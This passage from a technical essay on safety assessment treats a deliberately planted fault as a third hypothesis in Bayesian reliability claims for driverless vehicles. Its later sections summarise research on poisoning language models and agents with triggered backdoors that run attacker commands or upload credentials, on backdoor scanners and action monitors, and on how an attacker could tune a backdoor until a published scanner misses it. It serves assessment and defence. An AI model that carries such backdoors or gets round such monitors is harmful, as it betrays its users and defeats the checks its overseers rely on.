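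In practice, it is hard to know where the probability should come from. Littlewood and Strigini describe a range of cases, from recreational vandalism by large crowds, where there are plenty of data and some hope of extrapolating, to one-off attacks by hostile governments, where they think statistical extrapolation is "close to impossible". A fault planted in one company's vehicles by one patient person is much closer to the one-off attacks. A poorly supported probability may be inaccurate, but they still prefer to state one explicitly because it lets other people see and challenge the expert's reasoning, and because a comparison between two designs may hold over a wide range of values.

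The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Neither shows how to infer the rate at which an attacker will act from a clean record. Littlewood and Strigini instead defend a judgement about whether the attack will happen, which an assessor can state for a whole period without assuming that attacks arrive at a steady rate.

Suppose an assessor of Faller's software judges there is a 2% chance that someone will send the number in the next five years. Averaged over that period, this is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 46 times the SIL 4 limit. The average is useful for that comparison, but the assessor should not reduce it just because another thousand hours have passed without an attack, since those hours are evidence against an attack only if an attacker would probably have acted by then.

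## Recalculating the claim with a planted fault in the prior

An assessor who can state a probability that someone has planted a fault can put it into the prior and recalculate the claim. No published CBI model seems to do this. Salako and Muhammad, whose 2025 paper reviews the main CBI results, mention security only as one of several properties that might also need conservative answers. Popov (2017), in *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks*, treats a successful attack as adding new failure-causing inputs to industrial control software. *Informaticology* (2012) suggests a Bayesian approach, with a probability of perhaps one in a million that an engineer is malicious and near certainty that such an engineer could covertly insert a fault. The formulas below come directly from Bayes' theorem, not from a published CBI theorem.

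### A third hypothesis

The worst-case prior for confidence in a bound had two possibilities, a good vehicle with a pfm of ε and a bad one with a pfm just above p. A planted fault adds a third, with prior probability π. The first two share the remaining 1 − π in the same proportions as before, because θ is the assessor's confidence given that nobody has planted a fault.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Chance of n clean miles | Is the claim true? |
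|---|---|---|---|
| Good vehicle | (1 − π)θ | (1 − ε)ⁿ | Yes |
| Accidental faults, pfm just above p | (1 − π)(1 − θ) | (1 − p)ⁿ | No |
| Planted fault | π | 1 | No |

The last row is pessimistic in two ways. It assumes that a vehicle with a planted fault has no other faults and never meets its trigger during the test, so the vehicle is certain to produce a clean record. It also counts the claim as false for every such vehicle, because the pfm in service then depends on what somebody decides to do. The claim is therefore now slightly stronger, requiring both that nobody has planted a fault and that the pfm is at most p.

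By Bayes' theorem, the least favourable confidence after n clean miles is

(1 − π)θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / {(1 − π)[θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ] + π}

When π = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. The extra term in the denominator is constant, so it does not change which positions are least favourable, and the good and bad vehicles stay in the same positions in the worst-case prior.

Suppose a vehicle has driven the 69 million miles that give 95% confidence in parity with human drivers, with θ = 0.9. If the assessor then sets π = 0.01, the three terms are about 0.884, 0.047 and 0.010, and the confidence falls to 0.884/0.941, or 94%. This loss is small, and more driving can restore 95% confidence, but at higher values of π it cannot.

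### The confidence ceiling

The limit is easiest to see when ε = 0, so that the good vehicle is fault-free. As n grows, the term for accidental faults shrinks to nothing, while the other two stay the same. Confidence rises towards

(1 − π)θ / [(1 − π)θ + π]

and never passes it. This is the confidence ceiling. With θ = 0.9 and π = 0.01 it is 0.891/0.901, or 98.9%. Doubt about independence produced a ceiling of the same shape, with perfectly clustered failures in place of the planted fault.

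In a group of 1,000 such systems, 10 would have planted faults, 891 would be fault-free and 99 would have accidental faults. A long enough test eliminates the 99 with accidental faults and leaves 901 with clean records, 10 of which have planted faults.

The probability of a planted fault has therefore risen from 0.01 to 10/901, or about 0.011, even though the vehicle has done nothing suspicious. Its clean record has ruled out accidental faults, which makes both a fault-free system and a planted fault more probable. The increase is small because the assessor was already fairly sure that the system had no accidental faults. With θ = 0.1, there would be 99 fault-free systems, 891 with accidental faults and the same 10 with planted ones. After the test, 10 of the remaining 109 would have planted faults, so the probability would have risen from 1% to about 9%.

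Setting the ceiling equal to the required confidence c gives the break-even value of π, at or above which no amount of failure-free operation is enough:

π / (1 − π) = θ(1 − c) / c

| Required confidence | Break-even π, θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.52% |
| 99% | 0.90% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| 99.9% | 0.090% | 0.050% | 0.010% |

For a high θ, the break-even value of π is a little below 1 − c, because an assessor who sees a 5% chance of sabotage can hardly be 95% confident that all is well. For a low θ, it is much lower. A long test can make up for a weak prior if planted faults are excluded, but if they are possible, an assessor who starts at θ = 0.1 loses the 95% claim at a π of about half a percent.

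The cost rises steeply just below the break-even value. When ε = 0, the number of demands needed is

n ≈ (1/p) · ln{(1 − θ) / [θ(1 − c)/c − π/(1 − π)]}

and the expression in square brackets goes to zero as π approaches break-even. Take a protection system with θ = 0.9 for fault-freeness and a required confidence of 99% in a pfd of 10⁻³. It needs about 2,400 clean demands if π = 0, about 3,200 if π = 0.005 and about 9,300 if π = 0.009. At π = 0.01 the claim is out of reach.

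*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar effect outside reliability engineering, in police line-ups where every witness picks the same suspect. It assumes a 50% prior probability of guilt and uses published error rates for eyewitnesses. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses. It then declines, because a fourth and fifth agreeing witness are more typical of a biased line-up than of a fair one. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

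### The vehicle example

The vehicle's engineering goal is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, not zero, so even a good vehicle will eventually have a fatality. This lowers the ceiling slightly and turns it into a peak. The following figures are for parity with human drivers (p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) and θ = 0.9:

| π | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence | Highest confidence possible | Miles at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
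| 0 | 69 million | approaches 100% | no peak |
| 0.001 | 71 million | 99.9% | 844 million |
| 0.01 | 92 million | 98.8% | 632 million |
| 0.02 | 122 million | 97.6% | 567 million |
| 0.03 | 171 million | 96.5% | 529 million |
| 0.04 | 290 million | 95.3% | 502 million |
| 0.05 | no distance is enough | 94.1% | 480 million |
| 0.1 | no distance is enough | 88.5% | 412 million |

Raising π from 0 to 0.01 adds 23 million miles to the test, and raising it from 0.03 to 0.04 adds nearly 120 million. No distance is enough if π is above roughly 0.0425. The break-even formula gives a higher limit, 0.045, because it leaves out the chance that a good vehicle has a fatality during the test.

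Confidence falls after the peak for the same reason. With π = 0.01, 632 million clean miles almost rule out an accidental fault. After that, the comparison is between a good vehicle, whose chance of a clean record keeps shrinking, and a vehicle with a planted fault, whose chance stays at 1. Confidence falls to 77% at 30 billion miles, almost exactly as in the two-city model with a doubt of 0.01 and no driving in the second city, because miles that cannot reveal the danger enter both formulas in the same way.

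No fleet has driven close to the distances at which the fall would matter. If Waymo's 271 million miles contained no fatality, an assessor with θ = 0.9 would have 99.4% confidence in parity at π = 0, 98.3% at π = 0.01 and 93.8% at π = 0.05. An assessor with θ = 0.1 would have 67% confidence at π = 0 and 63% at π = 0.01. So if θ is high, the value of π already affects the claim for a fleet of that size more than another hundred million miles would.

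### Surviving future demands

A claim about future operation needs one more number. Let q be the probability that somebody uses the trigger during the period the claim covers, if there is a planted fault. A vehicle with a planted fault has come through the past n miles for certain and comes through the next m with probability 1 − q. If θ is the probability of fault-freeness given no planted fault, and x is the pfm of a vehicle with accidental faults, the probability of surviving the period is

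R = {(1 − π)[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] + π(1 − q)} / {(1 − π)[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ] + π}

The assessor again takes the x that makes R smallest, and at that point R again equals (1 + m/n)(1 − x)ᵐ. For θ = 0.9 and a future five times as long as the past, R was 94.0% without a planted fault. With π = 0.01, R is 93.5% if q = 0.5 and 93.0% if q = 1. An assessor who has no grounds for choosing a particular q has to use q = 1.

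The formula does not quite give the worst case when q is below 1, because a vehicle with a planted fault might also have accidental faults. Allowing for both lowers the 93.5% by about 0.2 percentage points. When q = 1, accidental faults make no difference to such a vehicle because it fails anyway.

Salako and Muhammad show that when a system may be fault-free, the worst-case probability of surviving a fixed future period rises to 1 as clean demands accumulate. A planted fault breaks this result. The limit becomes

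1 − πq / [(1 − π)θ + π]

With θ = 0.9 and π = 0.01, it is 98.9% for q = 1 and 99.9% for q = 0.1. The fraction is the updated probability of a planted fault multiplied by the probability that someone will use it.

A low q helps a great deal. The break-even condition is now

π / (1 − π) = θ(1 − c) / [q − (1 − c)]

For 95% confidence and θ = 0.9, the break-even value of π doubles from 4.5% to 9.1% when q falls from 1 to 0.5. If q is 5% or less, 95% confidence is achievable for any value of π, because even a vehicle certain to contain a planted fault would have at least a 95% chance of getting through the period. But q grows with the length of the period, so an assessor who extends the claim from one year to five has to re-estimate q.

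Bishop and colleagues describe the result of such a calculation as a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which past operation supports the required confidence. They express it as a multiple, k, of the past. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate and all of them drive equally far, the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the period since production started. With θ = 0.9, a required confidence of 95% and q = 1, a planted fault shortens the horizon as follows:

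| π | Horizon as a multiple of past miles | Clean miles needed to cover the next 350 million | Horizon after one year of steady production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 112 million | 12 months |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 177 million | 9 months |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 294 million | 6 months |
| 0.03 | 0.63 | 554 million | 3 months |
| 0.04 | 0.22 | 1.6 billion | 5 weeks |
| 0.046 or more | none | no distance is enough | none |

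Bishop and colleagues propose this method for gradual deployment, in which each stage of safe operation justifies a larger one. At π = 0.03 or 0.04 the method still works in theory, but the operator would have to increase the fleet's mileage so slowly that it might not be worth the trouble.

### Expected harm

A survival probability does not distinguish between one death and a thousand. This is often acceptable for accidental faults, since failures would come one at a time and the operator could stop the fleet after the first. It may not be acceptable for a planted fault, because a trigger such as a date could activate the fault in every vehicle at once.

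Let H be the number of deaths if someone uses the trigger, and count each accidental fatality event as one death. The expected number of deaths over the next m miles is at most

{(1 − π) · m · [θε(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)x(1 − x)ⁿ] + πqH} / {(1 − π)[θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ] + π}

where x now takes the value that makes the whole expression largest. Without the terms for the planted fault, this is m times the worst-case expected pfm that Zhao and colleagues use.

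Let θ = 0.9, π = 0.01, q = 0.1 and H = 100, with ε as before and 350 million miles to come. Human drivers would cause about 3.8 deaths over that distance. After 69 million clean miles, the vehicle's expected total is 0.34 deaths, with 0.23 from accidental faults and 0.11 from the planted one. After ten times as many clean miles, the accidental part falls to 0.06 while the planted part rises slightly to 0.12, so the planted fault's share of the expected deaths grows from a third to two thirds.

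The result is proportional to H, and the record contains no information about H. If the fault could affect only one junction and kill one person, it would add about 0.001 to the expected number of deaths. If it could kill 10,000 people by acting across the fleet on one day, the expected number would be about 11, or three times the figure for human drivers. The assessor's confidence in parity would still be 94%, so a vehicle can meet a confidence requirement and still be expected to kill more people than the drivers it replaces.

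### Changing the assumptions

If each demand has a probability t of containing the trigger by chance, a system with a planted fault has a (1 − t)ⁿ chance of a clean record over n demands. The π in the denominator of the confidence formula becomes π(1 − t)ⁿ, so a clean record becomes evidence against a planted fault.

How quickly π falls depends on t, the chance of meeting the trigger on each demand. For a 32-bit trigger and uniformly random inputs, t is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ demands to have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger. Suppose the vehicle had the same chance of meeting its trigger on each mile. Then 95% confidence, which was out of reach before at π = 0.05, would require about 850 million clean miles. After 13 billion clean miles, a π of 0.01 would have fallen to about 0.002. This is a fivefold fall, rather than the twentyfold fall the 95% might suggest, because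 a good vehicle has only about a 25% chance of driving that far without a fatality.

If t is smaller than ε, a planted fault is harder to find than the good vehicle's own rare failures, and confidence still eventually falls. If the assessor has no evidence about t, the worst case is t = 0.

The third hypothesis assumes that the tampered vehicle has no accidental faults. This is conservative but hardly realistic, since someone who alters the training data does not remove the vehicle's other faults. If planted and accidental faults are instead independent, the clean record is equally probable with or without a planted fault. π therefore stays at its initial value, and the confidence is (1 − π) times what it would have been without the possibility of tampering.

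Under this assumption, confidence no longer eventually falls, so the fall was a product of the pessimism about the third hypothesis. The ceiling on confidence remains, but it is now 1 − π, so the break-even value of π for 95% confidence is 0.05 instead of 0.0425. The required distance drops from 92 million to 90 million miles at π = 0.01, and from 290 million to 218 million at π = 0.04. An assessor could defend independence if the attacker had no influence on the rest of the design. It would be harder to defend if the attacker were an insider who also worked to remove other faults so that the vehicle would pass.

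The formula makes room for π by reducing θ and 1 − θ in proportion. Another assessor might subtract π from θ alone, reasoning that the original 90% was for a vehicle that was good in every respect. The prior probabilities are then θ − π for a good vehicle, 1 − θ for accidental faults and π for a planted one. With ε = 0, the ceiling is 1 − π/θ and the break-even value of π is θ(1 − c), which is 0.045 in the vehicle example. The required distances barely change: 93 million miles at π = 0.01, 174 million at 0.03 and 300 million at 0.04.

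The effect is much larger if the assessor does not separate planted faults from other faults at all. An assessor might state 90% confidence in the vehicle and accept that the other 10% could include sabotage, but not say how much. CBI then requires the least favourable division, which assigns the whole 10% to a planted fault, and no clean record can raise confidence above 90%. To get any benefit from road testing, the assessor must therefore commit to an upper limit on π, even a rough one.

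### Whether a small π can be ignored

A tiny π has little effect at modest levels of confidence, so a developer could rightly object to letting a remote possibility of sabotage dominate a safety case there. At higher levels, it can make the claim impossible to support. With θ = 0.9 and π = 0.001, the distance required for 95% confidence in parity increases from 69 to 71 million miles, which is well within the uncertainty of the other inputs. For 99% confidence, it increases from 222 to 233 million. For 99.9%, the requirement is 436 million miles if π = 0, but no distance is enough if π = 0.001.

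Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why stringent claims are so much more sensitive. Their subject is scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. An analysis that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance only if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

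If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, then the chance of a catastrophe with a flawed argument is one in a million. Including this risk makes the estimate a thousand times the published one. If the published estimate had been 10%, the same doubt would have changed it by only about 0.01 percentage points.

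The formula still applies if A stands for "nobody has planted a fault". Suppose an analysis of accidental faults puts the chance of disaster during the period at one in a million, and the assessor believes π = 0.001 and q = 0.1. The second term is then one in 10,000, a hundred times the first, so further work on accidental faults could reduce the total by no more than 1%. Ord and colleagues set aside errors due to fraud, and their examples are honest mistakes in theory, modelling and arithmetic.

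They also consider the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate as raise it. It could for middling probabilities, but when the estimate is already extremely low, almost any value of P(X | not A) will be higher, so the correction raises it. A planted fault is an especially clear case because somebody put it there to cause a failure.

People tend to quote only the first term. Strigini (2023) argues in a workshop presentation that engineers should state both what follows if a safety argument is correct and how confident they are in the argument, and should acknowledge the risk from the remaining doubt. A π of one in a million, the illustrative figure in *Informaticology*, would not visibly change any of the vehicle results. It would still rule out a claim that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in ten million, unless q were also small.

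Cryptography offers an extreme example. Many protocols need large prime numbers, and sometimes an adversary supplies the number. Each round of the standard Rabin-Miller test catches a non-prime with a probability of at least 3/4, so 64 rounds reduce the chance of accepting one to at most 4⁻⁶⁴, or 2⁻¹²⁸. Gunn and colleagues point out that this assumes the computer is running the test correctly. They estimate that, over a month, ordinary memory errors have about one chance in four trillion of flipping a particular bit that would make the program accept every number. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended error rate. The flipped bit is irrelevant to a user who tolerates one error in a million, but for one who wants 2⁻¹²⁸ it accounts for almost all the risk, and running a thousand more rounds would not help. Memory protected by a single parity bit, checked every tenth of a second, would reduce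 the error rate to about 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

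## Setting and lowering the probability of a planted fault

The formulas that allow for a planted fault require a value for π, which an assessor cannot get from the operating record. In the vehicle example, 95% confidence is impossible if π is 5%, so the assessor needs at least a rough estimate of π.

### Why past cases are a poor guide

An estimate based on how many comparable products have turned out to contain a planted fault would leave out the most successful faults. *Cyber security* (Kuypers, Heon and colleagues, 2014) describes how criminals added chips to Mastercard card readers in 2008, either at the factory or shortly afterwards. The readers reached shops in apparently original packaging, and almost the only sign of tampering was three or four ounces of extra weight. The chips sent card data to the criminals, causing an estimated $50 million to $100 million in losses. A fault that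 nobody has triggered yet causes no losses for anyone to investigate.

Suppose investigators know of two products with planted faults among 10,000. The true rate is about 0.2% if they find one planted fault in ten, and about 2% if they find one in a hundred. They cannot tell from the count alone which rate is correct.

Attackers choose their targets, so even a correct average probability of a planted fault across all products would be too low for a product that somebody particularly wants to sabotage and too high for most others.

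### Access, gain and cost

An assessor can instead consider who was in a position to plant a fault, what they would gain and what it would cost them.

Access is the easiest of these to investigate, though more people often have it than first appears. *Evaluating and Mitigating Software Supply Chain Security Risks* (Ellison, Goodenough and colleagues, 2010) points out that a buyer such as a US defence programme typically knows only its direct suppliers, although those suppliers' own suppliers can also insert defects. Patches and upgrades create further opportunities to do so after delivery. For a driverless vehicle, the people with access might include the contractors who label photographs, whoever built any ready-made network the developer started from, and everyone who can change an update.

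*Informaticology* used one in a million as an illustrative probability that an employee is malicious. If 500 employees have access, their combined contribution to π at that rate is at most about 0.05%. This leaves out employees whom an outsider bribes or blackmails. It also leaves out any outside organisation with a reason to attack this product, and such an organisation could easily account for most of π.

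An attacker's potential gain depends on the product and its users. A backdoor in vehicles that will carry millions of passengers is worth more to an extortionist or a hostile government than one in farm vehicles, and its value grows with the size of the fleet. An assessor who chose π for a trial of 100 cars should therefore reconsider it if everyone involved knew that the same software was meant for 100,000.

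### A worked estimate for a firewall

Kuypers and colleagues show how to turn such considerations into a number. They imagine an organisation choosing between two firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network. Firewall A comes from a reputable domestic company, while Firewall B is cheaper but its maker is based in a hostile country. The planted fault would copy the file describing the network's defences and send it to the adversary.

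Kuypers and colleagues divided production into research and development, design, manufacturing, and delivery, and allowed for parts from outside vendors and for later maintenance. For each stage, they needed the probability that someone introduces the fault and the probability that someone finds it. The probability that a fault enters at a given stage and reaches the customer is the probability that someone introduces it there multiplied by the probability that every later check misses it. They assumed that all these events are independent.

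Four experts supplied the probabilities through a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and the organisers combine them. After two rounds of interviews, the averages implied a probability of about 0.5% for firewall A and between 56% and 61% for firewall B, depending on who maintained it. With a loss of $1 million if the adversary got the file, the best choice was firewall A maintained by a third company, although this cost $150,000 more than the cheapest option.

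The decision was fairly robust because the two firewalls differed so much, but the individual probabilities were much less reliable. Some of the experts' estimates differed by orders of magnitude, which Kuypers and colleagues attribute to unstated assumptions that remained despite their efforts to word the questions clearly. They present the numbers as an illustration and say that accurate results would need more experts.

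Averaging can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose four experts put π for a vehicle at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 2.8%, nearly all of it from the last expert. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.3%. With θ = 0.9, the vehicle needs about 157 million clean miles for 95% confidence in parity if π is set to the ordinary average, and about 76 million if it is set to the geometric mean. The experts should therefore explain their reasons to one another before anyone combines their numbers, and the assessor should report how much their estimates still differ.

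### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

Recent experiments have made it much clearer how hard it is to plant a fault in a language model. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, with university colleagues, tested the earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more data.

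Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

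The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. Souly and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

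Several 2026 studies have begun to fill these gaps. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained the models further on clean data, and then had them operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make a model download and run a program of the attacker's choice. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. With only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the figure was 1.4%, in a single training run. A backdoor that takes harmful actions and survives later training therefore seems to require more than 250 poisoned documents, but not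 so many that an attacker couldn't plant them.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned models to do ordinary work correctly but also upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year, the trigger. Across 161 training runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often succeeded. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the resulting models also misbehaved without the trigger, which would make them easy to catch in testing.

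An outsider must also get the poisoned text into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a web page would reach it. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 72% of comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, for an overall chance of 0.13%. To place 250 documents, an outsider would therefore have to try to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

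They also found that later training removed more of the poison's effect in larger models, but Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoors better. One study tried to instil a preference between two companies and the other tried to instil a fixed command, so neither trend can safely be assumed to hold for other behaviours.

### What the experiments imply about π

π is roughly the probability that someone tries to plant a fault multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds and escapes notice. The experiments bear only on the second factor. Suppose an assessor had put the chance of an attempt at 2% and the chance of success at 10%, on the grounds that an attacker would need to control a large share of the data. That gives a π of 0.2%. If the experiments persuade the assessor to raise the chance of success to 90%, π rises to 1.8%. However cheap the attack, π cannot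 exceed the 2% chance that someone tries, although a low price may also tempt more people to try.

An assessor should be careful in applying these results to a vehicle, because they concern language models that train on public text, whereas a vision system may train mostly on photographs from the company's own cameras. A stranger who posts comments on web pages cannot easily alter those photographs, though a labelling contractor might find it easy to mislabel a few hundred of them. The experiments still give a reason not to rely on the size of a data set as protection.

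### A range, and the question in reverse

A single value of π would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. It is better to state a range, such as 0.1% to 2%, explain the choice of each end, and calculate the claim at both.

If the experts cannot agree on a range, the assessor can ask how large π may be before the claim fails. For a vehicle with n clean miles, the formula for confidence rearranges to give the highest tolerable value:

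π / (1 − π) = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ · (1 − c)/c − (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ

If the right-hand side is negative, the claim fails even without a planted fault. For parity with human drivers and θ = 0.9, the results are:

| Fatality-free miles | Highest π for 95% confidence | Highest π for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.3% | claim fails at π = 0 |
| 200 million | 3.4% | claim fails at π = 0 |
| 271 million | 3.9% | 0.36% |
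| 500 million | 4.25% | 0.81% |

With 271 million clean miles, people who disagree about whether π is 0.1% or 2% can still agree on the 95% claim, since both values are below 3.9%. They cannot agree on the 99% claim without settling whether π is below 0.36%. The table also shows when better evidence about π would be worth paying for. If every value in dispute is below the limit, an inspection for planted faults could add support but would change the decision only if it found something.

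### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose someone inspects the finished network for backdoors and finds none. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the inspection raises an alarm if there is a planted fault, and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that it raises one if there isn't. A clean result then has probability 1 − d with a planted fault and 1 − f without one. By Bayes' theorem,

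new odds = old odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

where the odds are π / (1 − π). A π of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 0.5% means odds of 1 to 199. Getting from the first to the second takes a factor of 19/199, or 0.095, so d must be about 0.905 if there are no false alarms. In the vehicle example, this would turn a 95% claim that no distance could support into one that takes about 80 million clean miles.

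False alarms make a clean result weaker evidence that no fault was planted. If the inspection raises an alarm on half of all sound networks, d has to be 0.952 to achieve the same reduction. An alarm multiplies the odds of a planted fault by d/f. With d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, it would raise π from 5% to 49%. A developer who keeps inspecting until a result comes out clean, and reports only that one, is therefore withholding the most important evidence.

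For ordinary capability tests, the factor is close to 1. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so a good score leaves π almost unchanged.

Repeating an inspection helps only if it could find a fault that it missed the first time. If each inspection had an independent 90% chance of finding the fault, one clean result would reduce a π of 5% to 0.52%, two to 0.05% and three to 0.005%. Suppose instead that the method can never find 8% of planted faults but finds nearly all the others. Its overall detection rate is still 90%, so one clean result again gives 0.52%. Two give 0.42%, and no number of further repetitions will get below that.

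### Reported detection rates

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one of the more practical scanners. It relies on three regularities: a trigger distorts how a backdoored model distributes its attention over a prompt, such models tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to poison them, and approximate versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. The scanner prompts the model to produce memorised text, searches that text for likely triggers and ranks them. It requires access to the model's files but no prior knowledge of the backdoor.

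Microsoft's researchers inserted backdoors into models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and tested the scanner on them. Microsoft says the scanner is effective and has a low false-alarm rate.

An assessor choosing a value of d for the formula also needs to know how many models the scanner was tried on, because a rate measured on a small sample is uncertain. If a scanner found 18 of 20 backdoors, its measured rate would be 0.9, but by the classical method the true rate could be as low as 0.72. With no false alarms, a clean result would reduce a π of 5% to 0.52% if d were 0.9, but only to 1.5% if d were 0.72.

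The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on networks the teams had not seen, including image classifiers, language models and programs that learn by trial and error. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's parameters. It is quick but works less well on large networks. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful.

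In one round with language models, the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. The evaluators then tried these detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst detector performed close to guessing. The same kind of change made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models. In the image rounds, which are closest to a vehicle's vision system, detectors that did well on networks from their own round often did poorly on networks from another.

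Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, as one would expect if each team's methods miss different faults. This suggests that an assessor with money for two inspections should commission them from different teams.

Pallakonda and colleagues report on a monitor that checks each of a model's actions before the computer carries it out. In its recommended form, the monitor caught every malicious action and raised false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate ones. But every malicious action in the test was the same upload command in a different conversation, so the result shows how consistently the monitor catches that command and gives little evidence about other commands. Such a monitor does not change π. It reduces the chance that using the trigger does harm, which has the same effect in the survival formula as lowering q.

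### Why d may be lower in practice

The d in the formula is the detection rate for faults that a real attacker would plant in this system. Researchers mostly measure detection rates on backdoors they made themselves, and there are several reasons to expect a lower rate in practice.

Researchers tend to choose backdoors that are easy to define and score, typically a fixed phrase that reliably produces a fixed response. Microsoft says that its scanner works best on such backdoors and has more trouble reconstructing triggers for varied outputs, such as insecure code. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that handle images as well as text, so someone assessing a vehicle cannot use its results to set d for a vision system.

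A backdoor planted by another group is a better test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a different detection method on two backdoored models that other researchers had released. For the first model, the method's leading suggestions were phrases about being deployed, which were close in meaning to the real trigger. For the second, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method suggested requests disguised as role-play by an archaic character. The suggested prompts did not set off the backdoor in either model, so an inspector would still have to recognise them as a warning.

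Some strong detection results also depend on information that an assessor won't have. TrojAI's evaluators found that a simple statistical test on a model's internal signals could usually detect when a backdoor was active, but they had trained the test on examples containing the trigger. An assessor who had those examples would know the trigger and could test the model with it directly.

A capable attacker can also run a published scanner before releasing the network and keep changing the backdoor until the scanner misses it. The scanner might then detect almost none of that attacker's backdoors, even if it finds 90% of those in a benchmark. An inspection method that the attacker does not know about or could not run is therefore more useful.

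An assessor might therefore use the published rate as an upper limit on d and also calculate the claim for lower values. With no false alarms, a clean result reduces a π of 5% to 2.6% if d is 0.5, and to 4% if d is 0.2. In the vehicle example, 95% confidence is possible only if π is below about 4.25%. Both reduced values are below that limit, but at 4% the vehicle would still need 290 million clean miles.

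### Removing a fault without finding it

A developer could also retrain the network to try to erase any backdoor, without knowing whether one exists. If retraining erases a backdoor with probability r, π falls to π(1 − r), so an r of 0.9 would be enough to lower π from 5% to 0.5%.

Ordinary further training does not remove a planted fault reliably enough. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, and that the speed depended on how they had inserted it.

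TrojAI's teams developed methods specifically for removing backdoors. One, selective amnesia, retrains the network on randomly labelled examples until it loses both its normal task and the backdoor, then restores the normal task by training on a small set of correctly labelled examples. Reese and colleagues call this and another technique promising, but conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean.

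The programme scores removal by multiplying the proportional fall in the backdoor's success rate by the share of normal accuracy that the network keeps. This score is useful for comparing methods, but it does not give r. A treatment that cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% would score very well. Yet if a hundred vehicles pass a marked stop sign and each has an independent 5% chance of misreading it, at least one almost certainly will.

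Retraining also produces a new version of the system, and miles driven by the old version count less as evidence of the new version's reliability. A developer who wants to retrain as a precaution should therefore do it before the road test.

### Backdoors that no feasible inspection would find

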